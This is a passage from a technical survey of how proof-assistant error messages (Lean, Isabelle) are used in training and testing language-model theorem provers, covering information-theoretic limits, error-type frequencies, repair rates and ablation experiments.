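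Other developers include the error messages in prompts at test time. *Hilbert* (2025) prompts the model with Lean's error message and a list of possibly useful theorems, and asks it to analyse the error step by step. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) attempts a direct proof using Goedel-Prover-V2 with its self-correction, and breaks the theorem into smaller parts if that fails.

*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) supplements the compiler's error messages with explanations written by a language model. *Compile to Compress* (2026) recommends conditioning a prover's revisions on the type of error. Many different failed proofs produce the same few messages, so a model might learn a response to each one and apply it to new theorems.

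*Compile to Compress* attributes these recurring types to the structure of Lean's kernel and tactic language. But most of these messages appear before the kernel runs, and their grouping depends partly on choices made by Lean's developers. If the developers split one message into five, a prover trained in this way would have five types to learn from, even though the logic would be the same.

Some vivid examples of a model using error text come from outside proof assistants. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that writes logic puzzles as input for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true. In one puzzle, Z3 does not recognise the constant `yumpus`, an invented word for a kind of animal. The trained model moves the declaration of `yumpus` above its first use and changes nothing else. In another, Z3 reports that `not` has received two arguments,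 and the model replaces the whole expression with `xor`, which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

The base model is less successful with such messages. It may repeat almost the same program or make changes that don't help, even though it can use the language's symbols. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a model can be fairly competent in a formal language and still need training on its error messages. The message about `not` also doesn't mention `xor`, so the model has to infer the expression's intended meaning from the puzzle.

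The table compares the main provers. Its last column covers the text that reached each prover after pretraining, according to its developers.

| System | Date | Base model | Proof assistant | Where feedback text enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldur | 2023 | Minerva | Isabelle | Supervised examples and test-time prompts: error messages |
| DeepSeek-Prover | May 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | Lean 4.7.0-rc2 | None described; verdicts select the training proofs |
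| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, with further pretraining | Lean 4.9.0 | Supervised examples and test-time prompts: printed goals; possibly also reinforcement learning inputs |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base (7B) | Lean 4.9.0 | None described; verdicts select proofs and set most of the reward |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | Lean 4.9.0-rc1 | Supervised examples, reinforcement learning inputs and test-time prompts: error messages |
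| Prover of Milikic and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3 | Lean 4 | Reward: predicted goals and error messages |

Only Milikic and colleagues let feedback text influence the reward. In Goedel-Prover-V2, the reward comes from Lean's verdict and is purely formal apart from a length penalty, but the model reads English messages as part of its input.

### An old version of Lean

Four of the six rows involve a version of Lean from 4.7 to 4.9. Ren and colleagues kept the testing environment of V1.5, and Lin and colleagues evaluated on Lean 4.9.0-rc1 in line with earlier work. On the download page for Goedel-LM's *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*, the developers also tell users to install Lean 4.9. A shared version makes benchmark scores easier to compare. But Lean has changed a good deal since, and a user on the Lean Zulip thread was already calling this version "ancient" in July 2025.

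Lin and colleagues evaluated Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean 4.9, thirteen numbered releases before Lean 4.22.0 introduced named errors. The messages in that evaluation therefore had no error names and no links to explanations in the manual. The paper gives the Lean version only for the evaluation, but the correction samples for training probably came from the same version. If so, the prover's correction training did not include the later versions of messages that Lean's developers rewrote for beginners, such as the one about the Natural Number Game's form of induction.

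Users have asked about newer versions. Zhao wondered how much time and money it would take to retrain such models, and in December 2025 Bas Spitters asked whether there were plans to support recent versions of Lean. The February 2026 archive of the thread contains no reply to him.

The experiments in the papers on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Goedel-Prover-V2 remove printed goals or error messages but never reword them, so they do not show whether the wording matters. A better test would keep Lean 4.9 and its library, paraphrase the fixed English in each message, and leave the source positions and printed terms unchanged. If the prover then repaired fewer proofs, it would probably have learned to associate particular sentences with particular edits. Running the prover on a newer Lean would be a poor test because an upgrade changes the library as well as the messages, and a proof might fail because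 a theorem has a new name.

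## Whether a checker's message can carry knowledge of the world

A paraphrase test of this kind would show whether a prover depends on the wording of Lean's messages, but not where it got the knowledge behind that dependence. The prover might have learned it from the messages or from pretraining on ordinary text. Distinguishing the two requires a definite account of what a message can add.

### The message as a function of the proof and its environment

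Let c be the attempted proof, including the theorem statement, and let E be the formal environment. The message m is then

m = F(c, E),

where F stands for checking the proof and printing the result. *Compile to Compress* uses a function of this kind from programs to messages, in effect with E held fixed. Since many failed proofs share a message, a reader usually can't recover c from m.

If checking is deterministic, the same c and E always produce the same m. Shannon's theory measures information by the uncertainty it removes, and here no uncertainty about the message remains once c and E are known:

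H(m | c, E) = 0.

A prover has c, because it wrote the proof, but it may not know E. The information that the message gives it about E is

I(m; E | c) = H(m | c) − H(m | c, E) = H(m | c).

The part of the message that a prover could not predict is information about the environment, E. Suppose a prover writes `exp` and assigns equal probability to Lean accepting the name and rejecting it as unknown. Lean's response supplies one bit of information about E. The same response would give no information to a prover that could already predict the function's name in that file.

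Jovan Gerbscheid posted a more striking case on the Lean community's forum in 2023. He had asked Lean to match two expressions, one of which treated the natural numbers as a ring. He expected the match to fail because the natural numbers are not a ring, but Lean timed out, reporting that the "maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached" and naming the option that changes this limit. The message contains almost no mathematics, but a reader new to Lean can learn from it that Lean has a limit, what it is and how to raise it.

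People chose much of what is in E, including the names, the lemmas in the library, the tactics and the hints. Let W be a fact about the world, for instance that many beginners come to Lean from the Natural Number Game. W doesn't follow from E, but E is evidence for it, because Lean's developers wrote a special message for those beginners' mistake. For a given proof, m depends only on E, so the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

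I(m; W | c) ≤ I(E; W | c).

A message therefore can't contain more evidence about people than the environment E does, and it usually contains far less because it reveals only a small part of E. Messages can also repeat words from c. If a prover names a variable `breath_seconds`, Lean will print that name in the goal, but the name came from the prover.

### Timeouts and limited computation

The formula doesn't hold when a time limit depends on a clock, because whether a slow proof finishes within sixty seconds depends partly on the computer and what else it is doing. Lean's heartbeats reduce this problem by counting small memory allocations instead of seconds, which makes timeouts "more deterministic across different hardware", according to the Lean manual. Milikic and colleagues set limits of 800,000 heartbeats and 180 seconds per command when they collected their benchmark. When they later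 reran 2,004 of the programs, Lean's verdict differed from the stored one in four cases, for which they don't give the cause.

To cover such cases, F needs a third input for the state of the hardware. A clock-based timeout then carries a little information about how fast or busy the computer was. This is knowledge of the physical world in a strict sense, but it is of little use for proving theorems.

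The other limit is that Shannon's theory ignores how much computation a learner can do. A message that contains no new information in Shannon's sense can therefore still help a prover that knows c and E. A prover could have memorised Lean's source code and still be unable to work out what Lean would print for a long proof. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One of their motivating examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone. By the usual measures it gained almost no information, since the games' rules and its learning algorithm are short to describe, yet it plays better than people do.

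So even a large improvement from training on error messages would not show that the prover had learned anything from outside the formal environment. The messages might only have given the prover the result of a computation it could not do itself.

A model can also absorb E into its weights and approximate F. Milikic and colleagues trained a model that does this by predicting the feedback of Lean 4.15.0. On a measure of exact matches with Lean's comments, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.969 on valid programs and 0.623 on invalid ones. In one failed proof it correctly identified the tactic and the conflict between types, but wrote "type mismatch" where Lean had "application type mismatch". Lean's real messages would therefore still give this model new information, mainly when proofs fail.

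### Content, reading and retention

Someone who says that error messages bring human knowledge into a prover's training could mean any of three things:

- *Content:* the messages contain world knowledge, which is information about people, language or the physical and social world that does not follow from the formal environment.
- *Reading:* the model needs world knowledge to use the messages.
- *Retention:* training on the messages preserves or strengthens knowledge that the base model already had.

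Each of these claims could be true without the others. A note in French saying that a theorem is false contains no information about France, but its reader needs some French. A prover might also keep its French through a training run that included no French.

A checker's messages can carry a little knowledge of the world. They occasionally hint at what beginners get wrong, and they are samples of English, so a model that had never seen the language could learn some word order and vocabulary from them. But Lean repeats the same sentences, so further copies of a message such as "unsolved goals" add no new English, though they may help a model learn when Lean uses the phrase.

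*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that tries actions and receives feedback in words but doesn't see its reward. The paper's guarantees apply only if the learner can already interpret the feedback, meaning that it can tell which hypotheses about the task are consistent with what it has read.

However, interpreting feedback can require little language. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with n options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. They measure difficulty as roughly the longest series of attempts in which each attempt could still reveal something new about the reward. The table gives their results, ignoring constant factors, and adds a case with ten options and five steps for illustration.

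| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | n = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | n^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | n × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | constant | 1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the position, which is a number. A program that can't process English could use it, and could also copy in a correction. In practice, Lean's positions are less helpful because Lean reports where a tactic failed, and the mistake may be earlier. In the miniF2F proof with 3 / 2 / 3, the numerals got the wrong type on the first line, but the error appeared on the second.

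Printed terms can also help a prover that doesn't understand English. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020) describes a model that repairs ordinary programs by reasoning jointly about the symbols in the source code and in the compiler's message. The model tracks symbols by linking the two in a graph. A prover can connect `exp` in an error with `exp` in a proof just by noticing that the strings are the same.

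A prover can also learn how to respond to an error message from the corrections Lean accepts. If adding a missing name often works after one message, and changing a type often works after another, the prover can learn both responses without understanding either message. World knowledge is therefore not necessary for using the messages, but it may greatly reduce trial and error.

Analyzing the messages alone can't settle the claim about retention, which concerns how training changes the model's weights. Goedel-Prover-V2's long English reasoning could keep its English in use even without error messages. Showing that the messages contribute would require training the same model with and without them, then testing both versions' knowledge of things other than proofs.

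### The argument that messages import human knowledge

The argument for import combines the three claims. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Lean's messages are in human language and reflect what people know.
2. A prover understands them by using knowledge from pretraining.
3. Training rewards proofs that make good use of the messages, and so strengthens that knowledge.

The conclusion is that human knowledge enters training even when the reward depends only on a formal verdict.

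The vocabulary of a checker's messages mostly concerns proofs rather than the world, which is an obvious objection to the premise about human language. The most common messages mention unsolved goals, unknown identifiers and failed arithmetic tactics. These words have technical meanings, and ordinary English may not help with them. It could even mislead, as in "motive is not type correct", where "motive" has nothing to do with anyone's reasons for acting. The objection is weaker for words like "finite" and "induction", because base models are trained on a great deal of mathematical prose, where these words mean nearly the same as in Lean. But what a model learns about these words from that prose is knowledge of mathematics and its language, not of the people who write it.

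A different objection to the premise about pretraining is that the base model's knowledge predates the feedback. If Qwen3 learned the meaning of "finite" in pretraining, a message containing the word imports nothing. I think this objection shows that "import" is the wrong word, at least for existing provers.

The checker's messages give the model chances to use what it knows, so they can affect that knowledge only through how training changes the weights.

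The remaining premise is about reward. A critic can reply that the reward for a given correction does not depend on the message's wording. It depends only on the corrected proof c′ and E, so the same correction would still score 1 if Lean printed its messages in Finnish.

But the wording can affect which corrections a prover tries. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability π(c′ | c, m) that the model writes c′ after reading c and m, and the message is part of that expression even though it is absent from the reward. Take Isabelle's message about being unable to find an induction rule, and suppose a model makes eight corrections. In four of them it follows an association from mathematical prose between induction and finite sets, and three of these pass. In the other four it ignores the message, and one passes. (The numbers are invented.)

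The average reward is 0.5. Under the weighting in Goedel-Prover-V2, each success gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5, so the weights of the corrections that follow the association total +1 and those of the others total −1. Training therefore makes the association more likely to guide the next correction, although nothing in the reward refers to it.

This reply shows that a purely formal reward can favour a policy that relies on pretrained associations, but not that this happens often or that the associations concern anything beyond mathematics. The same arithmetic would strengthen a response to a meaningless symbol if the symbol predicted success equally well.

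### Replacing the messages with codes

A thought experiment can separate the benefit of English from the benefit of any reliable signal. Two copies of a base model train on the same theorems, with the same version of Lean and the same rewards. One copy reads Lean's messages, while the other reads a meaningless code in place of each message. Each distinct message has its own fixed code, so anyone with the codebook could recover the original text, and no information is lost. If the first copy learns faster or ends up more skilled, the difference should measure how much knowing English helps.

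The experiment needs one refinement, because many messages contain printed terms. The table shows two ways of coding a pair of similar errors.

| Lean's message | Code for the whole message | Code for the fixed wording only |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown identifier `exp` | `K7Q2` | `ZB4 exp` |
| Unknown identifier `sin` | `M3XA` | `ZB4 sin` |

Coding the whole message hides the name at fault and the fact that the two errors are of the same kind. A model without the codebook could not apply what it had learned about `K7Q2` to `M3XA`. Here again, Shannon's theory does not account for the learner's limits. Finzi and colleagues point out that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any realistic observer who lacks the key. Coding only the fixed wording, and leaving positions and terms as they are, avoids most of this problem.

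In a precedent with human learners, *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They changed how the objects looked but kept the game's structure and reward, and had 120 people play each version. Players took 1.8 minutes on average with the original pictures and 4.3 minutes with plain coloured blocks instead. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of the 120 did so with the blocks.

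In a simpler game, new textures with no familiar meaning roughly doubled the time people needed. A reinforcement learning agent with no prior knowledge took about four million actions with either set of textures. A pretrained prover is more like the human players, so replacing its English messages with codes would probably slow it down. A model trained from scratch on formal proofs alone would be a useful control, because it should do about equally well with codes and with English. If it didn't, something other than knowledge of English would be causing part of the difference in performance.

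Dubey and colleagues also reversed the pictures' meanings, for instance by drawing the dangerous objects as coins and ice cream. Players then took 6.1 minutes, longer than with the plain blocks. The equivalent for a prover would be to swap the messages consistently, so that it gets the "unknown identifier" message whenever a goal remains unsolved, and the reverse. The messages would still carry the same information. If swapped messages hurt performance more than codes, the prover must be using the sentences' usual meanings, since unfamiliar text could not explain the difference.

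Unfamiliar text is a concern in the version with codes. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote theorem statements without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by reordering arguments or using different notation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate sometimes changed drastically, and in some cases a theorem that a prover almost always solved became nearly unsolvable. They studied statements rather than error messages, but a prover this sensitive to form might do badly with `ZB4` just because the string is odd. Olejniczak and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing a prover's attempts among several equivalent versions of a statement. The recoding experiment could use several codebooks and several English paraphrases, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of string.

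If the prover with codes started slowly but caught up with the one given English, enough training could make up for the lack of English. A lasting gap would be harder to interpret, since rare messages might never occur often enough for the prover to learn their codes. If there were no gap, the prover might have learned the codes easily, or both provers might be ignoring the wording and relying on positions and terms. Training a third copy with the fixed wording deleted would help to decide between these two explanations.

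Even a large, well-controlled gap would support only the weaker form of the claim about reading, that knowing English helps. It could not show that the messages contain world knowledge, because both copies receive the same information. It also would not show that the useful knowledge is about people or the physical world, because a model could learn much of the relevant English from Lean source code and documentation. Milikic and colleagues gave their models about 130 million tokens of such material before training them on verdicts and messages. To test retention, the experiment would also need to have both copies answer questions about ordinary subjects before and after training.

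The experiment also suggests that developers who want a prover to know little of the outside world, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, could as a precaution replace the fixed wording of error messages with codes. A prover that started without English would learn a code about as easily as a sentence, so it would probably lose little from the change. This would remove one source of human language, but the developers would also have to rename the items in the library, or names such as `zero_mul` would still reach the prover through the printed goals.

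## Which errors occur, and which get repaired

The number of codes a prover in that experiment would have to learn depends on how often different failed proofs produce the same message. *Compile to Compress* reports these frequencies by message *type*, which is roughly the fixed English wording left after masking identifiers and removing goal states and other details specific to one proof.

On miniF2F's test problems, three types account for 52% of the messages that Lean returned to the prover Kimina. The most common, at 22.60%, is "linarith failed to find a contradiction". (The tactic `linarith` proves linear inequalities by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction.) Unknown identifiers make up 16.31% and unsolved goals 13.58%. On PutnamBench, five types account for 55%. The most common, at 16.78%, is a wrapper around another error, and its masked version omits both the name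 of the tactic that failed and the error inside. Failures of `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, make up 13.50%, unsolved goals 11.31%, `linarith` failures 8.10% and unknown identifiers 5.59%.

(The paper's text attributes these counts to Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B, but the table's caption names Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B. The appendix repeats the figures under the second name, which is probably the right one.)

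The paper uses these counts to support its claim that many different failed proofs share a few messages. Programs that produce the same message often need similar corrections. A repair prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) relies on the same idea, with a separate instruction for each of several message types. After a type mismatch, the model should compare the expected and actual types, and after "no goals to be solved" it should delete the redundant tactic. For remaining goals, however, the instruction is only to prove them, which was already the model's task.

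### At least 2.7 bits per message

The shares on miniF2F put a lower limit on how much information the type contains. If type i has share p_i, the average information in bits is the entropy

H = Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i).

The paper gives only the three largest shares, the smallest of which is 13.58%. No other error type can be more common than that, so each of the remaining messages carries at least log₂(1/0.1358) = 2.88 bits.

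| Message type | Share p | log₂(1/p) | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| `linarith` failed | 22.60% | 2.15 | 0.48 |
| Unknown identifier | 16.31% | 2.62 | 0.43 |
| Unsolved goals | 13.58% | 2.88 | 0.39 |
| All others | 47.51% | at least 2.88 | at least 1.37 |
| Total | 100% | | at least 2.67 |

A pass-or-fail verdict gives at most one bit of information, and it gives the full bit only when a pass and a failure are equally likely. When a proof fails, the type of error message gives at least about 2.7 bits beyond the verdict.

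The same calculation gives at least 3.6 bits on PutnamBench. The paper's longer table of benchmark errors also stops at the top half, but two other tables list the twenty most common types among the errors used for training. Those types cover 95.52% of the messages for Kimina and 93.26% for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which raises the lower limits to about 3.2 and 3.8 bits. Fourteen equally common types would have an entropy of about 3.8 bits. There are therefore few common types compared with the number of possible proofs, but a pass-or-fail signal loses most of the distinctions between them.

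These figures describe the uncertainty of someone who knows only which prover failed and on which problem set. The prover also has the proof it wrote, and a script that never uses `linarith` rules out the most common error type on miniF2F. The error type may therefore give the prover fewer than 2.7 bits of information. Bits also don't measure usefulness, because distinguishing two error types helps only if they need different corrections.

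### Two messages of the same type

Masking also removes the printed terms, and the full message contains at least as much information as its type. *Compile to Compress* includes a failed proof that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n, and this proof shows how much can depend on those terms. Lean returns three errors for it, two of which are "unsolved goals".

The first comes from an induction whose base case requires 4⁰ to leave remainder 4 when divided by 12. But 4⁰ is 1, so the base case is false, and Lean's simplifier has reduced it to the goal `False`. No choice of tactic can complete this proof. The second unsolved goal is true:

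```
⊢ (4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 % 12 + 8 % 12) % 12 = 0
```

Here `%` gives the remainder after division. An available hypothesis gives 4^(n+1) congruent to 4 modulo 12, so the sum is congruent to 4 + 8 and therefore divisible by 12. The simplifier apparently failed to use this hypothesis because it is written in congruence notation instead of with `%`. The first goal requires a different induction, and the second probably requires only a change of notation, but the two messages are identical after masking.

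The prover in this example, Kimina-Expert, received the full text, so it could tell the two cases apart. It dropped the original plan and proved the whole divisibility claim by induction on n, and Lean accepted the proof.

The compactness that *Compile to Compress* describes thus partly results from the masking. Milikic and colleagues suspect that their model predicted Lean's full feedback less accurately for invalid proofs because of "rare and varied failure modes." Both can be true, since a small set of sentences can introduce many different goals.

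### The mix depends on the prover and the problems

*Compile to Compress* also describes the grouping as independent of the problems, because the same dominant types recur across benchmarks, though only several of them do. On ProofNet, which is based on undergraduate textbooks, `linarith` failures are not among the types that make up the top half for either prover. Goedel-Prover-V2's most common message there, at 21.75%, is "function expected", which Lean returns when a proof applies something that isn't a function to an argument.

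The mix of errors varies more across a wider range of models. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, sorted about 56,000 failures by 14 models into eleven categories. Failed arithmetic tactics made up 10.1% of failures on miniF2F but only 0.6% on miniCTX, whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas supplied with each problem. Syntax errors made up 8.0% on miniF2F and 18.7% on miniCTX. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.7 had 28.9% syntax errors and 2.5% type mismatches, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 2.3% and 27.8%.

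In software verification, a prover has to use names from a project it may never have seen. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on such projects, and about 49% of the failed theorems had an unknown name as their first error.

The figures for Kimina are also hard to interpret because they are shares of messages, not of failed proofs. One proof can produce several messages, and a single undefined name can cause an error wherever it appears, so the 16.31% for unknown identifiers doesn't mean that 16.31% of failed proofs contained one. *VeriSoftBench* avoids this problem by counting only the first error.

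### Repair rates by message type

*Compile to Compress* gives repair rates for Goedel-Expert and Kimina-Expert, which are Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Kimina after training on repairs. The rates come from the miniF2F problems that the original provers had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The table shows the error types that were among the ten most common for both Expert provers.

| Message type | Goedel-Expert: share of errors | Goedel-Expert: repaired | Kimina-Expert: share of errors | Kimina-Expert: repaired |
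|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | 23.83% | 0.34% | 17.43% | 0.03% |
| `linarith` failed | 19.79% | 0.07% | 19.54% | 0.12% |
| `omega` failed | 10.92% | 0.12% | 40.30% | 0.04% |
| Unknown identifier | 1.93% | 1.38% | 1.87% | 0.30% |
| Failed to synthesize | 1.32% | 4.04% | 1.67% | 2.02% |
| Unknown constant | 1.24% | 1.08% | 2.32% | 0.00% |
| Failed to unify | 1.13% | 0.00% | 1.81% | 0.00% |

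"Failed to synthesize" usually means that Lean could not find some structure that an operation needs. For example, comparing two complex numbers with `<` can cause this error because Lean's library gives the complex numbers no order by default. Goedel-Expert repaired these errors at almost sixty times the rate of `linarith` failures. But they are rare, so in 10,000 errors of all types we would expect about five repairs of this type, compared with eight for unsolved goals. The 4.04% repair rate is also based on only 11 problems.

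Because the repair rates are so low, it matters what counts as a repair. The paper defines the rate as the fraction of occurrences resolved, but doesn't specify whether the whole proof must then pass. Kimina-Expert's rate for "no goals to be solved" is only 0.35%, even though deleting a redundant tactic is usually enough to remove this error. This suggests that the whole proof must pass. If so, when the prover corrects an unknown name but a `linarith` failure remains elsewhere in the proof, the name error still counts as unrepaired.

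Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, used a less strict measure and easier theorems. Their prover proposes one tactic at a time. When Lean rejects a tactic, a second model is given the tactic, the goal state and the error message, and suggests a replacement. A repair succeeds if Lean accepts the replacement, even if the proof is never finished. In one run, the second model repaired 5,543 of 89,634 rejected tactics (6.2%), but the prover solved only 83 theorems that it had not solved without repair.

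The repair model fixed 14.6% of the cases in which a tactic such as the simplifier made no progress, 5.4% of unknown identifiers, and 1.8% of type mismatches, the largest named category. Failures to synthesize and related errors, the type that Goedel-Expert repaired most often, were among the least often repaired here, at 2.0%.

A likely reason is that this model could replace only the rejected tactic, while Goedel-Expert could revise the whole proof. In the miniF2F proof with 3 / 2 / 3, for instance, changing only the rewrite step could not correct the numerals on the line before. An error's chance of repair therefore depends on what the prover may edit as well as on the type of message.

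### Why common errors can be hard to repair

*Compile to Compress* attributes differences in repair rates to how local the fault is. Some errors have a small correction at a known place, while others reflect a flaw in the proof's overall plan. Lack of practice doesn't explain the low repair rates for common errors, since `linarith` failures made up 25.41% of the errors in Goedel-Expert's training data, against 2.30% for failures to synthesize. The paper also reports that, of 200 successful repairs inspected from the later stage of Goedel-Expert's training, 195 built on the failed proof and five started afresh.

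The `linarith` message also covers very different situations. Suppose a proof has established that x > 2 and calls `linarith` to show that x > 3. The tactic fails because the claim doesn't follow, and the prover needs a new argument. `linarith` also fails on x² > 4, which does follow but requires multiplying inequalities, and `linarith` doesn't do that by itself. Here the prover needs a stronger tactic or one extra fact. The message has the same wording in both cases, so the wording doesn't help the prover choose a repair, although the hypotheses printed below it may.

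Some of the relation between frequency and repair is a result of counting errors during a search. A prover that fixes an unknown name at its first revision meets that error once. If it can't get past a `linarith` step, it may meet the same failure in every revision, adding to the count each time. Unknown identifiers made up 40.38% of the errors in Kimina's training data but only 1.87% of Kimina-Expert's on the hard problems. (The problems were different too, and the prover had received more training in between.)

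*Magenta* (2026) reports a similar shift for Leanstral, a Lean model from Mistral, on 30 competition problems. Leanstral checks its work with Lean before submitting a proof to an outside verifier. Parser and syntax errors made up 8.18% of the errors in these internal checks but 0.79% of the failures after submission, while failed tactics and open goals rose from 42.70% to 63.78%.

Some errors are impossible for a prover to repair. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found 30 miniF2F problems whose theorem statements use a notation for sums and products that a newer version of Lean's library no longer accepts. All 6,360 attempts on these problems failed with the same parse error, because the provers could change only the proof and not the statement.

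### Missing library knowledge or missing mathematics

The type of error message gives some indication of what a prover lacked. An unknown identifier usually means a gap in its knowledge of the formal environment, which can have several causes. Klingner and colleagues found models inventing plausible lemmas such as `Padic.valuation_nonneg`. In the experiments of Li and Li, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B more often used names that had once been correct. They ran it with a 2026 version of the library, and 93% of the unknown identifiers in its failed attempts were valid in the 2024 version used for its original evaluation.

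Unsolved goals and failed arithmetic are harder to interpret, because the prover's idea may be right but badly expressed. *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the messages. People judged whether the informal argument accompanying each formal proof was correct. Of the 39 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs with a correct argument, 36 contained errors of Lean syntax, types or proof structure. *MathAdv* (2026) likewise describes many proofs that start from a reasonable idea but fail because of a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a lemma that doesn't exist.

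These findings don't carry over directly to the hard miniF2F problems, where no one has separated the `linarith` failures on false claims from those on true claims that the tactic can't prove. Still, Goedel-Expert's highest repair rates are for missing structures and unknown names, where the prover mainly needs information about Lean and its library, which fits the earlier argument that messages give a prover information about its formal environment. The twenty most common error types in each training set also concern only names, types, goals and tactics, so any knowledge of people or the physical world that enters through the wording of Lean's messages must come from the remaining 4% to 7%.

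## Experiments that remove or change the error message

The repair rates in *Compile to Compress* come from provers that always received Lean's messages, so they don't show how much the messages helped. Measuring this requires a comparison that gives the prover the same failed proofs and the same number of attempts but changes or removes the message.

### Training a repair model without messages

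In 2023, First and colleagues ran the oldest and best-controlled experiment of this kind, comparing three models on 6,336 Isabelle theorems. The first wrote proofs from the theorem statement alone. The second, Baldur's repair model, received the statement, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message. The third, a repair model trained for comparison, received the statement and a failed proof but no error message.

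One fresh proof followed by one repair solved 266 more theorems than the fresh proof alone, a gain of 4.2 percentage points, but a second fresh proof would have solved some of these too, so a fair comparison has to count attempts. Sixteen fresh proofs per theorem solved 34.8% of the theorems. Eight fresh proofs and one repair of each failure, at most 16 attempts, solved 36.3%, or about 95 more theorems. A second round of repair also helped a little. One fresh proof and two successive repairs solved 26.2% of the theorems, compared with 25.4% for three fresh proofs.

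The repair model without error messages proved some additional theorems, but it did no better than sampling new proofs with the same amount of compute. First and colleagues conclude that the information in the message is crucial to the gain from repair.

The model without error messages is a good control because it receives only failed proofs, so it still has the information that the proof failed. It was also trained without messages, so the format of its input does not change at test time. The comparison therefore measures what the message adds to that information.

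The comparison can't show which part of the error message matters, because the model trained without the message loses all of it at once. Isabelle's error message about the induction rule, for instance, came with the command and line number. Isabelle reports the first error in a proof, and First and colleagues note that this is typically in the first couple of lines. A model given the line number can try a different opening without using the sentence about induction. The gap between the two models is also small, and First and colleagues describe only one trained model of each kind, so part of the gap could be due to chance differences between training runs.

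### Removing messages from a trained prover's prompt

Lin and colleagues did a similar experiment with Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F. They raised the number of corrections per attempt from two to five and extended the model's context to 128,000 tokens. The 32B model then averaged 92.7% at pass@32 with error messages and did significantly worse without them, but the paper's text doesn't include the size of the drop.

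The paper describes this as a change to the prompt and does not mention retraining. The prover's correction samples had always included an error message during training, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar. If the prompt kept the instruction to analyse the error message, the model could not follow it.

The difference from Baldur can be stated exactly. Let S(a, b) be the share of problems that a model solves when it trains on input of type a and is tested on input of type b. Write m for input with messages and 0 for input without them. First and colleagues estimate S(m, m) − S(0, 0). Lin and colleagues estimate S(m, m) − S(m, 0), which is equal to

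[S(m, m) − S(0, 0)] + [S(0, 0) − S(m, 0)].

The first bracket is how much the message helps a model that has learned to use it. The second is how much performance drops when a model is tested on a kind of input it was not trained on. Lin and colleagues' result combines the two, so it would seem to show a benefit from messages even if the first bracket were zero.

Another of their tests suggests that the prompt's difference from the training samples does not fully explain the effect of removing error messages. They kept the messages but removed the model's reasoning from its previous attempts, leaving only the formal proof. This presumably also made the prompt less like the training samples, but performance fell only slightly. The comparison is rough, since removing one kind of text may affect a prover's performance more than removing another.

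With messages, the extended correction loop solved five more problems than the same model did without correction at a similar token budget. The loop's 32 attempts have a combined limit of about 4.1 million tokens. The model's 128 uncorrected attempts, with a combined limit of about 3.8 million, scored 90.5%. Even 8,192 uncorrected attempts reached only 92.2%. The five-problem gain comes from revising proofs and reading messages together, so it is an upper limit on what the messages contribute at this budget.

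### Training on repairs or on complete proofs

*Compile to Compress* instead compares training a prover to repair proofs with training it only to write more of them. Goedel-Direct is Goedel-Prover-V2-32B after further training on about 43,000 examples of its own successful proofs. Goedel-Expert's training set had 22,400 examples, half complete proofs and half repairs. With 64 attempts per problem, Goedel-Expert solved 63 of the 660 problems in this version of PutnamBench, and Goedel-Direct solved 28.

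The two provers also used their attempts differently. Goedel-Direct wrote 64 independent proofs. Goedel-Expert used a random search that, at each step, either starts a new proof or revises one of the failed proofs so far. A new start is as likely as revising any particular failed proof, so on average only about five of 64 attempts are new starts. In the rest, the prover receives a failed proof with its error messages and tries to repair it.

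Another comparison in the paper's appendix separates the effect of search from the effect of training. All results below use 64 attempts.

| Prover | Attempts | PutnamBench (solved) | MathOlympiadBench | ProofNet | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Fresh | 32 | 14.72% | 15.63% | 84.43% |
| Goedel-Direct | Fresh | 28 | 12.50% | 19.14% | 84.84% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Random search | 46 | 25.56% | 26.42% | 84.02% |
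| After supervised repair examples | Random search | 47 | 26.11% | 26.42% | 84.84% |
| Goedel-Expert | Random search | 63 | 30.28% | 23.72% | 84.43% |

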